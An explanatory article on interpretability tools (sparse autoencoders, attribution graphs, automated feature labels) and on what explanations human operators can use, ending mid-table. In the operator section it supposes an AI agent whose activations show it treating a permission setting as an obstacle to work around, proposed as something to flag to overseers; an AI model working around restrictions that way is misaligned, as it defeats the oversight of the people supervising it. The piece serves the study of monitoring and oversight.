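# From sparse-autoencoder features and attribution graphs to explanations an operator can use

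## Sparse-autoencoder features, dashboards and attribution graphs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's output from its intermediate computations. Most recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Researchers describe these models' internal computation mainly in terms of features and attribution graphs. A *feature* is an internal unit, usually learned by a second network, that researchers treat as representing a single concept. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of how features influenced one another and the model's answer for one prompt. Both are tools for specialists. An *operator* is a person who supervises or uses an AI system in live work and can approve, stop, correct or escalate what it does. Operators don't study the model's internals and need a much shorter explanation, in time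 to act on it.

A competent model continues the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The prompt never mentions Texas. The model may have worked out the state first and then its capital, or it may have memorised that sentences of this kind tend to end in "Austin". Both would produce the same answer, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

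### Activations, neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The text passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a block of neurons, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token separately. Both blocks add their results to a running sum, the residual stream, which the next layer reads. An *activation* is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. The activation for the token "Dallas" halfway up the stack typically contains thousands of unlabeled numbers.

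Early results discouraged researchers from interpreting a model one neuron at a time. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition model, researchers found a neuron that fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many concepts. If that is right, a model can represent Texas well without having a single neuron for it.

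The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a response to this. It is a second network, which researchers train to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, break its work into encoding, sparsification and reconstruction. Write *h* for an activation of *d* numbers. The encoder computes

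z = g(E(h − p) + c)

where *E* is a matrix with one row for each dictionary entry, and *p* and *c* are learned offsets. Each row measures how far the activation points in one particular direction. The function *g* then sets low scores to zero; in the traditional version it is the ReLU, which replaces every negative number by zero. The result *z* has *m* numbers, typically many more than *d*, and almost all of them are zero. Each entry is one feature, and its value in *z* is the strength with which the feature is active. The decoder goes back the other way:

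ĥ = Dz + b

Each column of *D* is a direction in the space of activations, so the rebuilt activation ĥ is a constant *b* plus a weighted sum of a handful of directions. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, on average, over a great many activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Ω(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity in *z*, and the constant λ sets how much reconstruction error to accept for a sparser code.

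*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, compares several rules for enforcing sparsity. An L1 penalty takes Ω to be the sum of the absolute values of *z*. It pushes most entries to zero but also shrinks the rest, so features look weaker than they should. TopK keeps the *k* largest entries for each input and discards the rest. JumpReLU learns a threshold and zeroes entries below it. The choice of *k* matters a good deal. In one experiment the survey covers, on artificial data with 128 known features, a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them with *k* at 20 but only 23.4% with *k* at 50. Recovery can't be measured this way on a real language model, because its true features aren't known.

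The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few parts and has no term for meaning. Researchers found afterwards that the parts often match human concepts, and they have to check this feature by feature. The match is often at the wrong level of detail. In *Circuit Tracing*, the methods paper that accompanies the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve. They found none; each "during" feature covered only some of the contexts. This is called feature splitting. In a related fault, absorption, more specific features take over the exceptions to a general one, which leaves features like "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles".

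Researchers now disagree about whether SAEs are needed at all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place, after the MLP's last matrix has mixed them together. They took the neurons' values before that matrix and used a better method for scoring importance. On a test of subject-verb agreement in the open model Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were then enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb form when everything else was held at its average value. Holding those neurons at their averages instead removed nearly all of that preference. The same number of SAE features did no better.

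In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline that both images share. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that in his preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron, taken separately) had one main job. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the same was true of about 70% of 500 sampled neurons in the older GPT-2 XL, and that a 2023 effort had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron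 does.

Ameisen and colleagues had reached a less favourable view of neurons, but they used a different measure. Their learned features scored well above neurons on automated tests of interpretability, whereas Arora and colleagues counted how many units it takes to reproduce a behaviour, so the two results can both hold. The dispute matters less than one might expect for giving operators usable explanations, because somebody still has to find out what a neuron stands for, as with a feature. SAEs remain in use, and Neuronpedia, a public website for inspecting features, lists sets of them for recent open models such as Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3.

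### What a feature dashboard shows

After training, a feature has only an index number for a name, such as entry 14110 of layer 20. Researchers use a page called the *feature dashboard* to try to work out what the feature stands for.

Most of the page is text. Researchers run the model over large public collections of documents and conversations, record where the feature is active, and display the snippets with the highest values, shading each token by how strongly the feature is active there. Ameisen and colleagues also include snippets with lower values, spaced from the maximum down to zero. These help because a feature's top examples can all seem to fit one concept even when its weaker examples fit several.

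Next to the snippets, a dashboard lists the output tokens that the feature promotes and often those it suppresses. These lists come from the model's weights. The last step of a language model converts the final activation into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, so one can compute what the feature's direction would add to each score. The lists are most informative for features in late layers, because the model does little further processing on their output. Some tools also collect the tokens that come immediately after the feature's strongest activations. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) describes a feature for which all of these tokens were "8", although the promoted tokens had nothing to do with the number. Researchers call this a "say 8" feature because it relates to the next word rather than the current one.

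The last item is the *label*, a short natural-language description of the feature, which a language model usually writes from the other items. In an attribution graph, the researcher can also look up which features feed into this one and which it feeds into.

For the Dallas prompt, the easiest features to interpret are those near the model's input and output, such as one that fires on the word "Dallas" or one that promotes the token "Austin". The features in between are harder to interpret. One of the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, is active on text about law and government in Texas. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the legal aspect hardly matters for this prompt, where the feature contributes simply as a Texas feature, but could matter a great deal for another prompt. The dashboard looks the same in both cases because it describes the feature over all texts.

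Experienced readers also misread dashboards. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought one feature represented results ending in 5, because of what tended to follow it in the sample texts. It actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They caught the error by plotting the feature over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, an exhaustive check that arithmetic allows. No such plot exists for a Texas feature, or for the many gradations of a model's refusal features.

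### How an attribution graph is built

An attribution graph traces influence backwards from one output token for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build theirs in five steps.

They begin by replacing the MLP blocks. An SAE would do badly here, because it describes what an activation contains and leaves open how the neurons produced it. A *transcoder* is a sparse network of much the same shape with a different target: it reads the input of an MLP and learns to imitate the MLP's output. Its features therefore stand in for the computation itself. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and may write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. If *a* is the vector of feature activities at each layer, the imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

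ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

and training minimises the squared difference from the true output, plus a sparsity penalty, over all layers together.

The cross-layer design itself simplifies the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a transcoder trained layer by layer gives a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer version collapses them into features of the first layer. The result is far easier to read, but it hides a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce one another. If the original model contains that loop, the graph is wrong about that part of the computation.

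The second step is to freeze attention. For each token, attention determines how much information to take from each earlier token, and these proportions depend on the input in a complicated way. The researchers record the proportions from the model's actual run on the prompt and hold them constant, along with the scaling factors that keep activations at a standard size. The remaining connections between features are linear, so their contributions add.

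With that in place they compute the influences. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where *a(s)* is the activity of the source on this prompt and *w(s→t)* is a weight. The weight adds up every route, through the residual stream and the frozen attention, from the direction in which *s* writes to the direction in which *t* reads. The edges into a feature sum to its total input, before the threshold that decides whether it becomes active. To take invented numbers: if a Texas feature has activity 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the edge between them is 2, and if a "capital" feature contributes another 1.5, the two together supply 3.5 of whatever "say Austin" receives.

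The fourth step accounts for the transcoder's errors in imitating the MLPs. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. For each layer and token, the researchers add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's output to the graph as an *error node*. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them. With the errors included, the replacement reproduces the model's output on the prompt exactly. It does so by construction, so the match isn't evidence that the features work the way the original neurons do.

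Last comes pruning. Even a short prompt can yield millions of edges. The pruning procedure makes all edge weights positive, rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and adds up the paths of every length between each pair of nodes:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where *A* is now the matrix of rescaled edges and *I* the identity matrix. From *B* one reads off how much each node influences the output through all its paths, and the procedure keeps the most influential nodes up to a chosen threshold. Ameisen and colleagues report the effect for a prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness here is a score for how much of the input to the important nodes the remaining features account for, with pruned nodes counted as error.

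| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 27 nodes is something a person could take in, and it has lost two fifths of the explanation by this measure.

On some prompts, freezing attention or setting errors aside can leave the whole explanation out of the graph. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks the correct option. It does not show how 1945 came to be marked as correct, because that happened through attention. In another case, the model refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the refusal could not be traced to its origin. An operator might particularly want explanations for odd inputs like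 this, which are also unlike the transcoder's training data.

### The Dallas graph

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, drew the graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. After heavy pruning, the graph has 42 features. With lighter pruning, their graphs for a range of other prompts averaged about 585 features each. Before anyone interprets it, such a graph is a set of points arranged by token and layer, with many lines between them. Several points may concern Texas, but nothing marks them as a group.

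Lindsey and colleagues simplified their graph by hand. They read the dashboards, named the features, and grouped those with related meanings and similar roles into *supernodes*, each treated as one step of the computation. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "capital" leads to "say a capital". These both lead to "say Austin", which promotes the answer.

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers also tested the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features led the model to complete the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most persuasive test, they took the California features from the matching prompt about Oakland, activated them in the Dallas prompt, and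 suppressed the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". They had fixed the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not fit the groups to the results. Arora and colleagues later found a comparable circuit among the raw neurons of a Llama model and could change its answer by steering those neurons. This makes it less likely that the Texas step is an artefact of one company's model or of transcoders.

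The graph also contains direct positive connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features, which bypass the "Texas" features. This shortcut operates alongside the two-step route, so the explanation "The model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then named the capital" is correct but incomplete. The published graphs are also a selected sample, because Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published successes.

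### Hours of reading, seconds to decide

Reading an attribution graph now takes much longer than producing one. According to Lin, since June 2025 anyone has been able to type a prompt into Neuronpedia and get a graph for Gemma-2-2B within seconds. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained reader can identify key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understand the overall picture in one to two hours, with more time needed for validation. Patel and colleagues also estimate one to two researcher-hours to annotate a graph in full. These estimates come from practice rather than a timing study, and they concern short prompts. Anthropic estimated a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words, whereas a current model's written reasoning can run to thousands of words. Each graph also accounts for only one output token.

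An operator may have only seconds to decide whether to let an AI system's next action go ahead. Four steps turn the graph into a statement that the operator could use. Labelling gives each feature a short description in ordinary language. Grouping merges features that play the same role on the prompt, such as the several Texas features, into one supernode. Summarising turns the grouped graph into a sentence or two about how the model reached its answer. Alerting reduces that summary to a signal that something needs the operator's attention.

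## What an operator needs from an explanation

A correct statement about a model's internals may still be useless to an operator. For example, "The model inferred Texas from Dallas and then named the capital" is a fair summary of the main route through the Dallas graph, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to approve or stop something. A definition of a useful explanation therefore has to start with the decision the operator faces.

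### Five conditions and how to test them

An explanation is *operator-usable* if it meets five conditions:

1. It bears on a decision the operator can take. To test this, list the actions open to the operator and ask whether anything the explanation might plausibly contain would favour one action over another. If the operator would approve whatever it contained, it fails.
2. It arrives in time. The time to compute it, read it and think about it has to fit before the deadline, and for busy operators as well as rested ones.
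3. Operators can understand it with the training they have. The test is to ask them what follows from it, for instance what the system will probably do next. Asking whether they found it clear is a poor substitute, because people can feel that they understand something and be wrong.
4. It comes with an error rate. Somebody has checked explanations of this kind against cases where the truth is known, and those cases resemble the operator's own.
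5. It changes the decision when it should, and otherwise leaves it alone. This takes an experiment in which some operators get the explanation and others, chosen at random, do the same work without it.

A single accuracy figure can hide the benefit of explanations in this experiment. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. Without explanations, operators stop 8 of the harmful actions and 30 of the 980 harmless ones. With explanations, they stop 14 harmful and 60 harmless ones. The share of correct decisions falls from 95.8% to 93.4%, but operators stop 6 more harmful actions and 30 more harmless ones. The explanations are therefore worth having if letting a harmful action through is more than five times as bad as stopping a harmless one.

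Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, apply a similar standard to interpretability research as a whole. They call work actionable if its findings guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability, and they count a decision as an action only if people would not otherwise have made it. They grade work on how precisely it specifies the action and how much evidence there is that the action helps. For explanations that people use alongside a deployed model, they propose testing whether human decisions improve, whether the audience understands the explanation, and whether the explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly. Requiring an error rate goes further than requiring stability, since a stable explanation can still be consistently wrong.

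They also object that interpretability researchers compare their methods only with other interpretability methods, and want comparisons with ordinary alternatives such as rewording the prompt. For an operator, the ordinary alternative is what the screen already shows: the image, the proposed command, or the AI system's own stated reason. An explanation drawn from the system's internals has to improve on those.

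### Three operators

Suppose a system marks a vehicle in a video feed as a missile launcher and asks a weapons operator to confirm the target. The operator can confirm, reject, or ask for another look with a different sensor, and may have only seconds. A list of the ten most active features would take too long to read, and the operator probably wouldn't be trained to interpret it. "Classed as a launcher mainly because of the tube on the roof" could work, because the operator can check the tube. If it is a drainpipe on a builder's truck, the operator rejects the target. The error rate is harder to supply, because a figure from clear daytime footage means little in smoke or at night. The operator would need to know which kind of footage it came from.

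An operator also needs to see the evidence against a recommendation. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Because every source had agreed, a summary of the reasons for firing would have repeated what Ramos already believed. Ramos argues firmly against letting a machine make the decision, but thinks an AI system that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. This is one officer's judgement about a hypothetical system, but an explanation that gives only supporting evidence is unlikely to help an operator notice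 that a recommendation is wrong.

Another operator might supervise an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The agent is trying to free up disk space and asks for permission to delete a folder called "old_backups". The operator can approve, refuse, or ask for a different approach. Suppose the most active feature is accurately labeled "deleting files". The operator learns nothing from this label, because the command already shows a deletion. The most important fact is probably whether another copy of the backups exists, and reading activations can't settle that because it depends on what is in the company's storage.

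An agent's internals can help with things that neither the command nor the log reveals. For example, its activations might indicate that it is treating a permission setting as an obstacle to get around. A usable message might be: "The agent may be working around a restriction. This warning has been right in about 7 of 10 past cases. Check the permission log before approving." (The rate is again invented.) The message includes a next step, but an operator without access to that log could not take it and would only be worried.

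A content reviewer has more time per decision than the weapons operator but makes far more decisions. Suppose a model has flagged a post as a threat, and the reviewer can remove it, leave it up, or escalate it. At 30 seconds a post, a reviewer gets through 960 posts in an eight-hour shift. An explanation that takes five seconds to read cuts this to about 823. "Flagged because it contains a threat of violence" isn't worth the five seconds, because the reviewer will read the post anyway. "The model seems to have missed that this is a song lyric" might be, at least for a reviewer who doesn't know the song. One sensible arrangement would be to show explanations only for posts that reviewers often misjudge without them.

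In all three cases the operator already has some evidence, and most true statements about the model's internals would add nothing to it. Requiring an explanation to add to that evidence is therefore a stricter test than requiring it to be accurate.

### Experiments on agent transparency

Human-factors researchers were working on a version of this problem, with robots and drones, before language models became widespread. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the *situation-awareness-based agent transparency model*, or SAT. It builds on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is going on, comprehends what it means, and projects what will happen next. SAT describes the information about an agent that would support each of these:

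- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing: its goal, its current state and its planned actions.
- Level 2 covers why: its reasoning, and the constraints it took into account.
- Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including how uncertain it is and how the plan might fail.

For the disk-space agent, level 1 would be that it intends to delete "old_backups" to free space. Level 2 would add that this is the largest folder and nobody has opened it for a year. Level 3 would add that the deletion will free enough space for the task and will be permanent.

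Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the levels on people directing a group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Every participant completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. In three of each eight missions, the agent's first choice was wrong because of outside information such as the commander's intent. As the researchers added levels, participants made better decisions and trusted the agent more, but their workload and response time did not increase.

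More information did not always help. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Wright, Chen and colleagues had participants guide a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and communicating with command. A route-planning agent suggested route changes and was right 66% of the time. One group saw only the suggestions, a second also saw the agent's reasoning, and a third saw the reasoning plus further information. Seeing the reasoning improved performance and made participants less likely to accept bad suggestions. When further information was added, performance fell and participants deferred to the agent more.

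Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir later reviewed 17 experiments of this kind in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They found a promising overall effect on situation awareness and performance, generally without added workload, though the effect depended on what the designers disclosed and how. This supports giving operators some account of an agent's reasons, but not the fullest account possible. The convoy experiment suggests that designers have to find the right amount for each task by trial.

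These results apply only in part to language models. The agents in the two experiments were simulated planners, so the experimenters knew the reasons for each recommendation and could display them correctly. For a language model, nobody knows the reasons in advance. The level 2 information has to come from the model's own account of its reasons or from an analysis of its activations, and either may be wrong. The experiments therefore show how correct reasons can affect an operator, but not what happens when some of the reasons are false. When some are false, increased trust is also a mixed result, because people may rely too heavily on an AI system whose explanations sound good.

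### What the rules ask for

The main US policy on such interfaces is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human action, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A weapon that cues possible targets but leaves the choice to the operator, like the one in the launcher example, is semi-autonomous.

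For both groups, the directive requires an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators", such as one that makes clear which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also provide transparent feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Nearly all of this is level 1 in SAT terms. The interface clause does not require the interface to show why the system classed an object as a target, or how likely the system is to be mistaken. Training fills part of the gap, since the armed services must make sure that operators understand a system's functioning, capabilities and limitations under realistic conditions. However, this general knowledge may not help an operator assess a particular vehicle on the screen.

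A separate clause in the directive, closer to interpretability, calls for technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), in a commentary for the think tank CNAS, notes that this wording was new in the 2023 version and connects it with the opacity of deep learning. The directive doesn't define "relevant personnel", who could be the engineers or the test staff. The clause calls for these people to be able to explain the technology, which doesn't mean that the operator receives an explanation.

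According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The January 2023 text was in force when the memorandum appeared, but an update may since have replaced it. CSIS wants the update to state that software which selects targets and directs weapons can itself be an autonomous weapon system, because people still tend to read the definition as being about the drone or the missile. In a letter to the Secretary of Defense, US Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by targeting recommendations from AI decision-support systems. For an operator who works mainly with such recommendations, the directive's scope may matter more than its wording on interfaces.

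Practice also lags behind policy. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects about responsible-AI tenets that the department issued in a 2021 memo. Four of the ten said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But without monitoring after deployment, nobody can tell whether an error rate measured beforehand still holds.

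Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, and override or stop the system. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what might help a person interpret the output. It doesn't require providers to supply such tools or to base them on the model's activations.

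Article 14 doesn't apply yet. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most of the high-risk duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The National Law Review also includes law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the listed fields, and gives medical devices and machinery as examples of the products. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it doesn't cover the weapons operator. An agent that manages files, or a model that flags posts, comes under Article 14 only if somebody uses it for one of the listed purposes.

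A supplier could in principle comply with both sets of rules by providing a clear interface, good documentation, training and a working stop control, without ever examining an activation. The directive does come close to the last of the five conditions. Before the military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that tests have shown that its interface and training let operators exercise appropriate judgement. But this standard applies to the whole arrangement, and a weapon could meet it without any explanation of its model.

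### Operators and investigators

Operators are only one of the groups that might want an explanation of a model. Orgad and colleagues match each audience with the decisions it takes and the kind of output that would help:

| Audience | Example of a decision | Useful output |
|---|---|---|
| Developers and researchers | Select training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; methods for changing behaviour |
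| Deployment engineers | Fix failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors |
| Domain experts | Check the reasoning; refine how they work | Explanations in terms of their own field |
| End users | Trust or override an output | A general reason in everyday terms; controls for steering the model |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system |

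Most operators are end users, though a weapons operator or a radiologist is also a domain expert. Operators make decisions about one case while it is still in progress. A developer can change the model, and an auditor judges the whole system, usually over weeks. The table omits incident investigators, who work after something has gone wrong. They can rerun the model on the same input and may need the full attribution graph and the evidence for each of its labels.

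Orgad and colleagues propose that researchers define the problem they want to solve, identify the audience, suggest concrete actions, test those actions in realistic settings, and judge the work by whether it beats standard methods and helps its audience. Much research completes only the first few steps of this checklist. Even at a 2025 workshop devoted to actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were marked insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer. There is also little evidence that interpretability helps end users. One of the paper's main examples is a system that combines GPT-4 with hand-written expert rules to extract clinical data, so that radiologists can audit the results. Its transparency seems to come more from the rules than from any reading of GPT-4's internals.

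One objection is that specialists should explain internals to investigators and never to operators. Investigators have hours, and they can test a proposed explanation by intervening on the model, whereas an operator can only accept or reject it. Operators may trust a false explanation too much because it sounds technical. An explanation also gives them more to read when they can least spare the time, and if they then make a mistake, it spreads the blame without having helped. Orgad and colleagues themselves cite earlier work finding that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance. On this view, operators should get reliable controls and a number to call for help.

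This argument is convincing against showing operators graphs or feature lists, but weaker against showing them a single sentence that specialists have checked beforehand. Investigators could establish from many past cases that a certain pattern of activations usually means an agent is working around a restriction, and measure how often it does. The operator would then receive the finding and its error rate, without having to judge the analysis behind it. Some decisions also can't wait for an investigation. Nobody can call back a missile or restore a deleted backup that has no other copy, and the relevant evidence may exist only inside the model when the operator has to choose. In live work, the operator is also often the one who decides which cases go to the investigators.

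The experiment required by the last of the five conditions would show which side is right, if it tests such sentences on operators who can already see the command, the image or the log. Until a given kind of statement has passed that test, it is safer to assume the objection holds, particularly where a wrong explanation could lead someone to take an irreversible action.

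## Automatic labels for single features

Before anyone can warn an operator that an agent may be working around a restriction, someone has to find out which of the model's features, if any, represent that behavior. A typical SAE has 16,384 to 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), far more than people can read through. Researchers therefore have a language model write the labels and then have a language model, sometimes the same one, grade them.

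### Writing a label

EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source labelling software, described the standard procedure in July 2024:

1. Run the model over a large body of text and record the passages on which the feature is active.
2. Show some of these passages to a second language model, the explainer, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
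3. Give the description to a judge, again a language model, and measure how well it can predict from the description where the feature is active.

For example, if the marked phrases include "over the moon" and "till the cows come home", a good explainer should produce a label like "idioms".

A feature's label depends on which passages the explainer is given. Explainers given only the strongest examples produced narrow labels that fit the weaker examples poorly. Passages drawn evenly from the whole range of activation strengths produced labels that fit better overall. Adding other information, such as the tokens the feature promotes, did not raise the scores much and often made the labels vaguer.

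Automatic labelling is cheap. At July 2024 prices, a million labels cost about $160 with GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model, and $3,400 with the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

### Scoring a label

In *simulation*, the judge uses the label to guess how active the feature is on every token of a text. The score is the correlation between the guesses *p* and the true activities *a*:

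r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²)

where ā and p̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the guesses rise and fall exactly with the feature, and 0 means that they are no help.

In an example from EleutherAI, a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The numbers here are invented. In the texts "Don't stop now" and "The bus stop", six words in all, the feature has activity 8 on the first "stop" and 0 elsewhere. Given the label "the word 'stop'", the judge predicts 10 for both uses of "stop" and 0 for the other words. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, which is 0.63. The correct label, "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'", would score 1. The broader label would be equally wrong about the feature but score 0.89 on a text of 100 words that uses "stop" five times, four of them after "don't" or "won't".

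Simulation also takes a lot of compute, because the judge has to produce a number for every token. In *detection*, the judge is given whole passages and identifies which ones activate the feature. EleutherAI ranks a feature's activations by strength, takes five passages from each tenth of the ranking, and adds twenty random passages on which the feature is inactive. The judge is given these passages in groups of five. Its score is the average of the share of active passages it finds and the share of inactive passages it rejects.

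A smaller test for the "stop" feature could use ten passages. The feature is active on five of them, three containing "don't stop" and two containing "won't stop". The other five are random passages that don't contain "stop".

| Label | Active passages found | Inactive passages rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" (correct) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| "the word 'stop'" (too broad) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 100% |
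| "'stop' after 'don't'" (too narrow) | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 80% |

The broad label scores as well as the correct one because none of the five inactive passages matches the broad label. If all five had been about bus stops, that label would have scored 50%, no better than guessing.

A third method, *fuzzing*, marks certain words in each passage, and the judge predicts whether those words activate the feature. This checks whether the label picks out the right words as well as the right topic. The average of detection and fuzzing scores correlated with simulation scores at 0.61, and computing it cost a small fraction as much as simulation.

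Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a label as weak, moderate or strong. The evidence is weak if the label rests only on selected activating passages, and moderate if the label predicts the feature's activity on unseen passages, both active and inactive. Strong evidence requires testing the label on passages chosen to mislead the judge and showing that it distinguishes the feature from similar ones. Detection tests that use random inactive passages therefore provide moderate evidence at best.

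### Output labels and labelling agents

Some features can't be understood from the passages that activate them alone. EleutherAI describes one in Pythia, a small open model, that was active on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern. It promoted tokens such as "her", "she" and "herself". Once the explainer was given these tokens, it could describe the feature as promoting feminine pronouns. The "say 8" feature that Lin described is the same type.

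Detection can't fairly score a label like "say 'she'", because it tests which passages activate the feature, while the label describes what the model will output next. A proper test is to change the feature's activity inside the model and check whether the output shifts as the label implies.

In a project for the SPAR research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne checked how often the standard procedure goes wrong, using the first 50 features of an SAE for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B and labels from Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling library. By their criteria, 19 of the 50 labels failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and another seven described the triggers of features that were really about the next token. Two were false. For example, a feature active on tokens ending in "u" was labelled "short substrings". The remaining three were unclear or far too long. One used 89 words, listing days of the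 week and time ranges, to describe what the researchers summed up as temporal information in formal event announcements.

They then built an agent to avoid these failures. It reads strong and weak examples and the tokens the feature promotes, proposes a label, and writes new sentences to test it. Some should activate the feature, some should not, and some come in pairs that differ only in the supposed trigger. One feature seemed to respond to the word "video", but it stayed inactive on the agent's sentences about music videos. The real pattern turned out to be recorded evidence. The agent can also steer the model by raising or lowering the feature to see how the output changes.

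This costs $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, or roughly $6,400 to $28,000 for an SAE with 16,384 features. At EleutherAI's 2024 prices, standard labels for the same SAE would cost between $3 and $56.

### When experts score worst

Parkhamchuk and Payne compared labels for the same 27 features from the agent, Delphi and human interpretability researchers. The researchers could use Neuronpedia's dashboards, test their own prompts and steer the model. The embedding score in the table measures whether a label is closer in meaning to passages that activate the feature than to passages that don't, and it doesn't require a judge.

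| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
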